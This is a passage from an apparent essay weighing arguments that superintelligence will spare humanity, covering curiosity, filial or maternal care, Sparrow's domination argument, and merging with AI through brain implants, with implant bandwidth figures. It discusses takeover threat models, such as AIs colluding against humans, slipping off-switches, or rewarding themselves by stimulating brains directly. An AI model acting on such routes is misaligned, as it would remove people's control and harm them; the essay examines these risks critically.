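An AI with a reward like this would gain nothing more from watching people once it understood them thoroughly. They would stay interesting to it only if they were unpredictable, and a war or a famine might be harder to predict than a quiet year. Designers could improve the reward by basing it on what the AI learns instead of on surprise, so that meaningless noise earned nothing, but neither formula includes people's wellbeing.

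Scientists provide plenty of examples of interest without kindness. American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV for decades because chimpanzees are so much like people, which is also a large part of why people find them interesting. Many of the scientists had excellent reasons, such as developing a vaccine. The US National Institutes of Health announced only in 2015 that it would retire its last research chimpanzees. The experiments eventually stopped because of concern for the animals and a declining need for the research, not because the scientists had lost interest.

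In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI interested in humans might still build minds it found more fascinating, using the matter and energy that could have sustained humans. If it valued people as part of its own history, it might preserve their brains or record how their atoms were arranged, without keeping the people alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident that humans would not be the most interesting use of matter. Musk could reply that a civilisation that evolved by itself is rare, and that an AI could not make a substitute for one. That would be a reason to keep some people, perhaps a few thousand in natural surroundings, but not to keep eight billion or to let anyone leave.

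According to Musk Wiki, Musk told Rogan that an AI that regarded misgendering as the worst possible thing might annihilate all humans to make sure it never happened. This is a good example of how a well-meant goal can go wrong, and "Find out the truth about the universe" could go wrong in the same way. That goal doesn't require keeping anyone alive, and how humans die is part of the truth about the universe. To be safe, a curious AI would also need to care about people, and that care, rather than its curiosity, would protect them.

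### Children who care and mothers who obey

Some family comparisons cast people as the parents and the AI as their grateful child, while others cast the AI as the parent. Wozniak's line about the "gods originally" is of the first kind, as is Son's claim that AI will live alongside people because humanity created and nurtured it.

The idea of a grateful child has very little support in nature. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?* points out that almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but that grown offspring look after their parents in only a few species. A rule from evolutionary biology, named after W. D. Hamilton, helps to explain the difference. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

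*rB* > *C*

where *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, *C* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is how closely the two are related, which is one half for a parent and child. A mother who gives up one future offspring so that her daughter can have three more satisfies the rule, because half of three is more than one. A daughter who feeds a mother past breeding age gains nothing by it, since *B* is zero, unless the old mother helps to raise the next generation. Human grandmothers do exactly this, and they pass on useful knowledge too, which probably explains why human beings are an exception.

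An AI shares no genes with its makers and did not evolve in a family, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. It could still learn filial duty from human writing, where the idea is common. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to learn a distorted version, just as evolution "trained" humans to reproduce but produced creatures who enjoy sex and use contraception. They imagine, for example, an AI that keeps people alive against their will, and another that stops people from having children and makes the last generation modestly comfortable.

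Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned that machines may come to want to survive, put AI in the role of the parent. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people would not be able to keep a much smarter system submissive. The only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it was "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he said developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. CNN reported that he did not know how to do this technically but thought researchers should work on it.

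Hinton was proposing that AI be made motherly, not predicting that it would turn out that way. He had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and two months after making the proposal he signed the same statement as Wozniak. Quoting him as saying that superintelligence will love us like a mother reverses his meaning, because he argued that it may well kill us unless somebody works out how to make it care.

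The proposal is attractive because maternal care tends to last and does not depend on moral philosophy or on the baby's being useful. Hinton thought that a caring AI would not want to remove its own maternal instinct, because it would not want people to die. The same tendency to preserve its goals makes a badly designed AI dangerous, but here it would help protect people. Anthropic's training experiments suggest that developers can make models behave considerably better by teaching them reasons for good behaviour and giving them admirable examples, so the project is not hopeless. However, that training has often failed to carry over to unfamiliar situations.

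Mothers in nature are less reliable than the proposal suggests. Hamsters sometimes eat part of a litter, and the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that mothers of many species, including humans, have often abandoned infants when food or help was short. Maternal instinct evolved because it helped mothers pass on their genes, and it can weaken when caring for a particular baby no longer does so. Engineers would have to give an AI a mother's devotion without making it depend on such conditions.

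The word "controlled" also needs qualifying. A baby's crying influences its mother only because she cares, and the baby has no means of its own to make her do anything. Like a pet, it has influence only as long as the love lasts. Most babies also grow up, and a good mother then gives up her power over them, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton's framing was wrong and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

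### Being free only with permission

Even if all these doubts are mistaken and a superintelligence is kind, competent and likely to stay so, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people should not want to be its pets. He begins with Minsky's line and thinks most readers have missed what is wrong with it, which is that people who have to be lucky in this way are already unfree, whether or not their luck runs out.

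The argument comes from the political theory of Philip Pettit. On one common view of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. This has a strange consequence for a slave whose master happens to be easygoing. If the master never gives an order, the slave counts as free. Pettit thinks that the slave is not free, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. He calls this condition domination. In the definition that Sparrow takes from him, one party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

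1. The first party is able to interfere with the second.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. The interference would affect at least some of the choices open to the second.

Power is "arbitrary" here if its holder can use it or not as they please, and nothing forces them to take account of the interests of those affected, as those people see them. It can be arbitrary without being random or thoughtless. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it. A dog in a loving home meets all three conditions, because the owner can shut the door, need not consult the dog, and thereby decides whether the dog goes out.

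Citizens therefore differ from pets in having the power to contest decisions. Sparrow describes legitimate power as "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must give reasons citizens can accept and must lose power if citizens are not persuaded. As a last resort, citizens must be able to overthrow them. An AI that listened to every complaint and then did as it liked would meet only the first requirement.

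Pettit also suggests a practical check, the "eyeball test", which is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, whatever their differences in wealth. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. He says many women and employees will recognise the situation. A well-run AI might spare people this anxiety, and they would then feel free. But the test assumes that people judge their position accurately, and they might not if they were contented pets.

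### Replies to the domination argument

One reply is that a superintelligence could act as an executive and leave the lawmaking to people. They would deliberate about what they wanted, and it would find the most efficient way to achieve their goals. Sparrow sees some merit in this and accepts that AI can be a useful tool for human purposes, but he sees a problem when the executive disagrees with the lawmakers. Nearly everyone who writes about superintelligence assumes that it could defeat attempts to limit its power. If so, it would carry out human decisions only because it wanted to.

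A stronger reply supposes that designers could guarantee that an AI would never turn against people. It would then seem strange to call those people its slaves. Sparrow admits that this case pushes ideas about liberty "to their limits". He answers that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to, and that domination depends on what the powerful can do. In his view, only an AI that could not want to harm people would leave them free. He doubts that designers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with one would count as a genuine agent. He also warns that permanently fixing an AI's motives would make any mistakes in them permanent.

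This is the weakest part of his case. It is hard to see why people should be less free under an AI that could harm them but never will want to than under one that couldn't. Pettit's theory faces the same difficulty when applied to humans. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of neighbours could always overpower any one person, so if the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Frank Lovett and Pettit have defended the theory in reply. Other critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how probable interference is, which would make people living under a reliably kind AI almost completely free.

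Even on their view, though, permanent dependence on an AI is risky. If an AI has a probability *p* of turning against people in any given year, the chance that it stays friendly for a thousand years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, *p* would have to be about one in 100,000, and nobody could measure a probability that small before handing over control. People who could still contest the AI's decisions could accept a higher *p*, because they could correct the AI when it went wrong.

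The most promising reply is that institutions might supply that power of correction. Nobody feels enslaved by a friend who could push them under a train, partly because the friend would go to prison. Similarly, laws, courts, a working off switch, or several AIs of similar strength monitoring one another could hold a powerful system accountable. Pettit's second condition would then no longer hold, however intelligent the system was. But these safeguards would have to bind the AI whether or not it agreed, and it must not be able to rewrite them, talk its way around them or wait until people lost interest. If the safeguard was several AIs, they might also gain more by cooperating with each other than by protecting humans, who would have little to offer them. This reply also requires governments to keep and strengthen their means of control, which is the opposite of what Son recommended in Seoul.

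Someone could also accept everything Sparrow says about domination and still decide that the benefits of superintelligence outweigh it. A superintelligence might cure cancer and end hunger. If it could save a dying child, the parents would soon set aside republican objections to domination. Many people already live at the mercy of an employer, a landlord or a government they never chose, and a gentle machine might free them from all of these, though it would ​become their one distant master. Sparrow does not deny that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would need to be spectacular and that people should regard the prospect as a "threat rather than promise".

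The degree of conflict between welfare and freedom depends on how well the AI understands people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He argued that rulers who face elections and a free press have to find out that people are hungry and do something about it. The power to object therefore serves welfare as well as freedom, because people can use it to correct rulers who are wrong about what their subjects need. A dog whose food makes it ill can only hope that its owner notices. If the AI never made such mistakes, this benefit would disappear, and people would have to choose between comfort and independence, a choice on which reasonable people could differ.

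It would then matter a great deal who made the choice. The signatories of the 2025 statement wanted both proof of safety and strong public support before anyone built a superintelligence. An investor and a president cannot consent for everyone, and people born later would have to live with the decision even if they could no longer reverse it.

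## The argument that humans will merge with AI

A merger is the only one of the four reassurances that promises people a share of the power. Pets and trading partners depend on what the stronger side decides, whereas people who had merged with a superintelligence would be part of the stronger side. Son's hope that people will "overcome our limits and evolve further" leans this way, but the best-known case for a merger is an essay that Sam Altman wrote in 2017, when OpenAI was less than two years old. Altman, in *The Merge*, reasoned roughly as follows:

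1. If two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict.
2. People and superhuman AI are heading for that position.
3. A merger would leave one side instead of two.
4. So a merger would prevent the conflict.

In his essay, Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humanity would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one.) He also wrote that people would have to "figure out what a successful merge looks like", and he asked for worldwide coordination. Altman was expressing a conditional hope, so anyone who cites the essay as a forecast that all will be well leaves out his conditions.

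### Three things called merging

"Merging" can mean relying on AI tools, wiring a brain to a computer, or copying a mind into one. Altman's 2017 essay is mostly about tools. He thought the merge had already started, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that it might continue with electrodes in the brain, or that people might just become "really close friends with a chatbot". He still described a gradual process in June 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). By May 2026 he was using milder language, and wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted that line with the 2017 essay.

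Elon Musk's version of the merger would require surgery. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals to it. He said in 2018 that the long-term purpose was a connection fast enough that people could "be symbiotic with AI", because communicating through fingers is "just too slow". In a 2024 podcast with Lex Fridman, he added that a person would seem to a much faster AI the way a tree seems to a person. At its strongest, the argument is that an AI will ignore or bypass people who respond very slowly, so people must communicate faster to have any say.

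The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes furthest, arguing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people could eventually move their minds into computers. Suppose surgeons replace a failing part of a woman's brain with a computer that does the same job, and she wakes up feeling like herself. If they keep going until nothing biological remains, it is hard to say at which operation she stopped being herself. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, forecasts human-level AI by 2029 and tiny robots linking brains to the internet in the 2030s. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to put nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. He said "we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

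| Meaning of "merge" | How it might keep people safe | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI tools | People and AI become partners who need each other | Already common |
| Brain-computer interface | People become fast enough to keep up with AI | Trials in people with paralysis |
| Copying minds | Some of the most powerful minds are human ones | Nobody has copied a human brain |

Altman's evidence that the merge has begun is good evidence only for what the first row describes. Someone who can't find the way home without a phone depends on it, but that dependence doesn't make the phone care about its owner. It also doesn't make what the second and third rows describe more likely, because both require discoveries in neuroscience that phone use won't produce.

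### What brain implants can do

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The volunteers will be people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier studies. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA's decision is permission to run a trial, and that the implant does not cure paralysis or restore movement.

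Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes how Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive Neuralink's brain implant, in January 2024. A swimming accident had left him paralysed from the neck down, and he had been using a stick in his mouth to work a screen. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. When he thinks about moving a cursor, the implant picks up the intended movement and software turns it into a command for a computer. This matters enormously to someone who can't hold a mouse. But Vance exaggerates when he describes the prospect as having AI "fused right into his brain", because Arbaugh's thinking still takes place in an ordinary human brain.

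Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each one picked up ten neurons, the implant would record from about one in every eight million of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the share of the brain that 1,000 electrodes can capture at 0.001 per cent at most. Aleph is developing a rival method, but nobody disputes that the sample is tiny. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reports that a more powerful implant is coming, but tripling the sample would still capture only a tiny share of the brain's neurons.

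Engineers have still achieved a lot with so few neurons. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) described a man with ALS whose speech most people could no longer understand. They implanted 256 electrodes and trained software to recognise the words he was trying to say. He could then converse at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. Neuralink has begun its own speech trial, which turns imagined speech into a copy of the patient's voice from before the illness. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed results are still to come.

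Other groups are trying to avoid surgery, as any merger for healthy people would probably have to. Meta trained a program on about 22,000 sentences to work out what nine volunteers were typing from the magnetic fields around their heads. The volunteers were typing with their fingers at the time, so the program read brain signals but did not yet replace a keyboard. Aleph maps blood flow with ultrasound sent through the skull, and another ultrasound company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). Blood flow takes a second or so to change after neurons fire, which is a handicap for anyone hoping to speed people up. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at Kurzweil's event was a non-working mock-up.

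Altman also co-founded a company in this field, Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. At launch it had a research programme but no device to demonstrate.

### A faster cable with a person at one end

Musk's argument is about speed, so it can be checked with numbers. Engineers measure information in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used this measure to ask how much information people handle when they do things. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. An English word has about five letters, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. The typist's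 rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to answer the objection that the mind is much faster than the fingers. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning one takes in 65 bits. A record holder learned the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with very little movement to slow him down. Memory champions stay within about a factor of two of 10 bits per second. One memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second, and another learned the order of a pack of cards at 17.7 bits per second.

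The table gives the speed of several ways of sending information out of a human head. The speech and handwriting figures use Zheng and Meister's one bit per letter. The headband and mouse figures come from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. Neuralink announced the record, according to Jin (2026) in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*.

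| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with a headband, no surgery | 0.3–0.5 |
| Implant that reads intended handwriting, 90 letters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that reads attempted speech, 32 words a minute | 2.7 |
| The same kind of implant in a faster study, 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Pointing with an ordinary mouse | 4.8–6.4 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Neuralink's record for pointing | 11.3 |

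Neuralink says its record beats most able-bodied people. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second, which is higher than the mouse study found, presumably because the tests differ. A score depends on the number of targets and how easy they are to hit. If a screen had 900 squares, for example, each correct click would be worth about 9.8 bits, so the record would amount to a little more than one correct click a second. This is a triumph for someone with paralysis. But Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and might as well use a telephone, so the record is also about where they would expect the gains to level off.

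A faster cable can shorten only the part of a task that consists of sending. Suppose a woman takes nine seconds to decide what to ask an AI and three seconds to say it, in eight words. An infinitely fast cable would cut the total from twelve seconds to nine, making her 1.3 times as fast. A paralysed man who spelled out the same request at 90 letters a minute would need about 27 seconds to send it, and the cable would make him four times as fast. In general, if sending takes up a fraction *f* of the time and the new cable is *k* times as fast, the whole task becomes

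1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

times as fast. However large *k* becomes, this can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*). The formula explains why implants can transform the lives of people whose bodies are the bottleneck and yet do little for people whose bodies work.

A faster connection into the brain would have a similar problem. The eyes already deliver about a billion bits per second, and people use only a tiny part of that. An implant also could not simply upload a skill. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pianist's skill is adjusted to particular hands, muscles and years of corrected mistakes, so another person's brain could not use a copy of the neural pattern behind it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant might one day write in facts.

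### Objections to the figure of 10 bits

Zheng and Meister's own survey includes rates well above 10 bits per second: 39 for natural speech in 17 languages, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Part of the difference comes from how researchers count, but a cautious estimate would be a range of about 5 to 50.

A more basic objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what a brain does. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, has put a number on this. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten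 possible positions and records them ten times a second. That requires

14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second,

just to describe someone's posture. He also imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision is worth one bit, but seeing the picture, aiming and throwing involve far more, and are most of the fun.

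Although Angle has a commercial interest in implants, he is right that nobody who wanted to see again would settle for a spoken list of what is in the room. But his objection is about what it is like to have a body, so it doesn't answer Musk's argument about keeping up with AI. Angle concedes a good deal of that argument, writing that if the estimate holds, bodies are not what limits people, and "The best candidate for replacement may be—our thinking."

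Jiang raises a different doubt, which is that every measurement so far comes from people using ordinary bodies, so there could be a faster stream of thought that no experiment has reached. How fast it would be is unknown, though Jiang gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. The brain evolved to run a body at the body's pace, and much of the complexity of skilled action is in the muscles, the spinal cord and the object in the person's hands. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who wrote with Yann LeCun that AI would have no drive to dominate, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

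Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a higher figure for the company's implant, over 200 bits per second. The company obtained it by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain signals which tone they had heard. This test measures how well the device can read a brain, but not how quickly a person can think of what to say.

None of these objections shows that merging with AI would let humans keep up with it. Even if human thought ran at 1,000 bits per second, a hundred times the estimate, it would still be 100,000 times slower than a decent home internet connection of 100 megabits per second.

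Kurzweil proposes adding machinery that does some of the thinking, which is a better answer than a faster connection between brain and computer. This would get around the brain's limit because the machinery would produce the extra thoughts. But it raises the question of how much of the combined mind would still be the person.

### How much the human half would decide

A person who is awake for 16 hours and absorbs 10 bits per second takes in 576,000 bits a day. A 200-word summary of a decision contains about 1,000 letters, or 1,000 bits. The person could read about 576 summaries a day if they did nothing else, or about 2,600 at the highest reading speed in Zheng and Meister's survey. If the AI half made a million decisions a day, the human half would see at most about one in 400.

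This doesn't prove that the person would lose control. A president also sees very few of the decisions that a government makes, and a judge can change a life with a single bit, guilty or not guilty. A few well-chosen bits are enough to steer a system that understands and follows them. But then the person's influence depends on the system obeying, which is a matter of alignment, and an obedient system could receive the same bits from a keyboard.

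Experiments with human-AI teams show how hard it is for a person to contribute once the AI is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

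Across the studies, human-AI teams tended to do better than their stronger member alone when that member was the human, and worse when it was the AI. Two of the experiments illustrate this pattern, which matters for superintelligence. In one, people telling bird species apart were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone.

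A little algebra explains the pattern. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *c* the chance that the person overrules it when it is wrong (and picks the right answer), and *w* the chance that the person overrules it when it is right. The team is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, the person has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time, the person has to be 99 times as likely. Few people could tell a superintelligence's mistakes from its insights that reliably, and a wire in the brain would not help them, because what they lack is judgement about the answers.

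The AI in those experiments is now old, and later studies have used language models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, and found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This supports Altman's milder idea of tools that elevate people, although the study did not test how the AI would have done alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models both alone and in the hands of the public, asking nearly 1,300 people to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not take up the model's correct suggestion.

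A defender could accept all this and reply that people might want a veto even if it made the combined system a little worse, just as countries keep elected amateurs in charge of professional armies. That is a good reason to keep the veto. But people and companies that gave it up would get faster and more accurate results than those that kept it, so the rest would be under constant pressure to give it up too.

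### Whether a merger could come in time, and for everyone

Merging with AI can't protect people from a superintelligence that arrives before the merger does. Son said in the summer of 2026 that superintelligence might be about two years away. His estimate may be far too early, but Neuralink did not say when its pivotal trial would finish, and that trial is only for people with ALS. Kurzweil himself expects human-level AI before brains are linked to the internet. A superintelligence might quickly invent the technology needed for a merger, but people would have to live with an unmerged superintelligence while they waited, and then let it design the devices that went into their heads.

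Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026) reports 12 implant recipients in September 2025, and the number had passed 30 fourteen months later. If it kept multiplying by 2.5 every 14 months, half of humanity would have an implant after about 24 years. This isn't a forecast, since early trials are deliberately small and a popular product could spread much faster, but it gives an idea of how far there is to go. The seven British participants all have severe paralysis, and NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* quotes the surgeon in charge on returning autonomy to them, which is a different aim from merging healthy people with an AI.

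Cost would matter too. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that an implant with surgery costs about $40,000. At that price, implants for eight billion people would cost $320 trillion, roughly three times what the world produces in a year. Musk's target is $1,000 to $2,000, with an operation lasting ten minutes. That would reduce the total to between $8 trillion and $16 trillion. Even then, 10,000 surgical robots working day and night would need about 15 years to operate on everyone.

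The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) objects that Altman's essay treats the future as fated, and objects to "the assumption of scale" that comes with this. Altman does write throughout about what "we" will become. If only a few million people merged, the others would face a new group with overwhelming power over them, and would be open to domination in Pettit's sense by people as well as machines. Altman wanted "one team", but a partial merger would more likely create a third, alongside unmerged humans and machines.

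### Whether joining an AI would align it

Even if engineers solved all of this and everybody had a fast, cheap link to a superintelligence on the day it was switched on, the argument would still need its third step, that joining two things leaves only one side. Connecting two systems doesn't by itself give them the same goals. *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that reproduces in cats, can live in a rat's brain, which is about as close as a link can be. Infected rats lose some of their fear of cats, which helps the parasite but endangers the rat.

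Biology also offers a much more hopeful example, which is probably the best model for a merger that works. The mitochondria that supply human cells with energy descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. Neither side can now survive without the other, and they hardly ever conflict. The merger works because mitochondria reach the next generation only if their host reproduces, so they have little to gain from its death. They have also lost nearly all their genes, many of them to the host. An AI linked to a person, by contrast, could run on other computers, copy itself and carry on if the person died. If either partner came to resemble a mitochondrion, it would be the human, who would be slower and would have handed over most functions to the AI. A superintelligence might not even need the human for energy.

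A link between a person and an AI also lets the AI influence the person. In his essay, Altman wrote that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do" and had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made an effort to stop. He offered this as a sign that the merge had begun. It is also evidence of what a close connection does when the system at the other end serves somebody else's goals. The feeds used a great deal of information about him to keep him looking at them, and the close connection gave them more influence over him without making them serve his interests any better.

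An implant could extend that influence even if it only read signals. Jiang lists what a detailed recording might reveal, including fatigue, emotion, where someone's attention is, and words they have considered but not chosen. A system with that information could learn which arguments worked on a person while the person was still listening.

It could also end up speaking for them. Brain signals are noisy, so a decoder combines them with a guess about what the person is likely to say. Suppose a man means "no", and his brain signals favour "no" over "yes" by three to one. If the software's language model considers "yes" nine times as likely in that conversation, the combined odds are

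9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1 in favour of "yes",

and the device gives the wrong answer in his own voice. Better recordings would reduce such errors, and the man could correct this one. But he would have to notice it first. Jiang argues that nothing a device decodes counts as a person's own statement until the person has recognised and confirmed it, and confirmation takes place at human speed. Neuralink's newest cursor jumps straight to the target that the software thinks the user intends. This is convenient and harmless for a cursor. For an opinion or a vote, a user who skipped the confirmation to save time would be letting the software decide.

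Devices that send signals into the brain go further, because they can change what a person likes. Surgeons already use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, often with excellent results. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a Dutch patient who had never cared much about music until his stimulator made him a devoted fan of Johnny Cash. When the stimulator was off, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended this, and it did him no harm. But he experienced the new taste as his own, and if a superintelligence changed someone's loyalties in the same way, that person might be just as sure they had chosen them.

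People would therefore need good reason to trust an AI before they connected it to their brains. The merger could not provide that reason, because afterwards they could not be sure that their trust was their own. The fourth reassurance therefore depends on a trustworthy AI, which the other three failed to guarantee.

Proponents could reasonably reply that influence might also run from the person to the AI. Developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often approve of things that they later regret. A direct reading of what someone really wanted might be a much better guide, and might well help an AI learn what people value. But an AI that has learned what people value may still not act on it, as is true of today's language models. An AI rewarded for producing signs of satisfaction in a brain would also have an incentive to produce them in the easiest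 way, which could be to stimulate the brain directly if the link allowed it.

### Making people smarter first

The strongest case for a merger is that enhanced people or copied minds would come before superintelligence and make AI safe, not that merging would tame a superintelligence that already exists. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a similar argument. It says people are unlikely to keep their grasp on the world without breakthroughs other than AGI, such as faster fusion of people and machines. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, would also like much smarter humans to work on alignment.

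This proposal avoids the main problem with the others, because it doesn't require anyone to trust an alien mind. An enhanced researcher would start with human values, and so would a copied one, to the extent that the copy was accurate. The copy might also think faster than any biological person. At 100 times normal speed, it would do a century of thinking in a year, and it could be one of thousands working on the problem together. It would be just as useful as a researcher whether or not it was "really" the original person, though that question would matter a great deal to the original.

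Copying a mind is much further off than implants are. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Scanning a human brain's connections would be far harder than storing the data. Zheng and Meister estimate that 50 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, could describe the strength of every connection. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of the chemistry that determines what the neurons do.

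Success would bring its own risks. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that engineers who only partly understood the brain might build powerful brain-inspired AI, without any particular person's values, before anyone could copy a whole brain. Evidence on intelligence and personality suggests that enhanced people would not necessarily be kind, and the first copied mind could copy itself many times to form a very large, unanimous voting bloc. A copy that worked for what felt like a century might also come to want different things from the person who volunteered. Even so, people have far more experience of humans with too much power than of machines with it.

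The difficulty is that useful enhancement would have to come before superintelligence. Suppose that enhancement takes *n* years and that superintelligence has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in each of them. Enhancement then comes first with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance that superintelligence arrives | Enhancement takes 20 years | Enhancement takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
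| 1% | 82% | 90% |

With these invented inputs, halving the time that enhancement takes raises its chance of coming first from 12 to 35 per cent, while delaying superintelligence raises it to 82 per cent without any progress in neuroscience. Anyone who believes in this route therefore has a strong reason to slow the development of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and to spend the extra time on enhancement. If AI companies carry on as they are and implants develop at the pace of medical trials, the top left-hand corner of the table is the more likely outcome. Altman himself wrote in 2017 that worldwide coordination "doesn't happen quickly, and we need it for this".

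## How much weight a leader's word deserves

Few heads of government have time to work through decision theory or the information rate of human speech. Someone who can't check an argument has to decide how far to trust the person making it, as patients do with surgeons. It helps to ask whether the speaker knows the subject, gains from a particular answer and has been consistent, and how their earlier predictions turned out. Industry leaders do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and so do their critics.

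### Who would know

The reassurances are claims about what a future machine will want. People who run or fund AI companies learn a great deal about chips, customers and the pace of improvement, but much less about what such a machine will want. Alignment researchers come closest to the relevant expertise, because they study how training affects what models do. But they have never observed a superintelligence either, so they can only make better guesses than a layman.

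The head of a laboratory can see models and test results that the public can't, but this helps listeners only if the leader is frank about them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, thinks many are not. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. This is one man's account of private conversations, and his speciality was the first stage of training, not alignment. If he is right, public statements are a poor guide even to what the speakers believe.

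### SoftBank's stake in the answer

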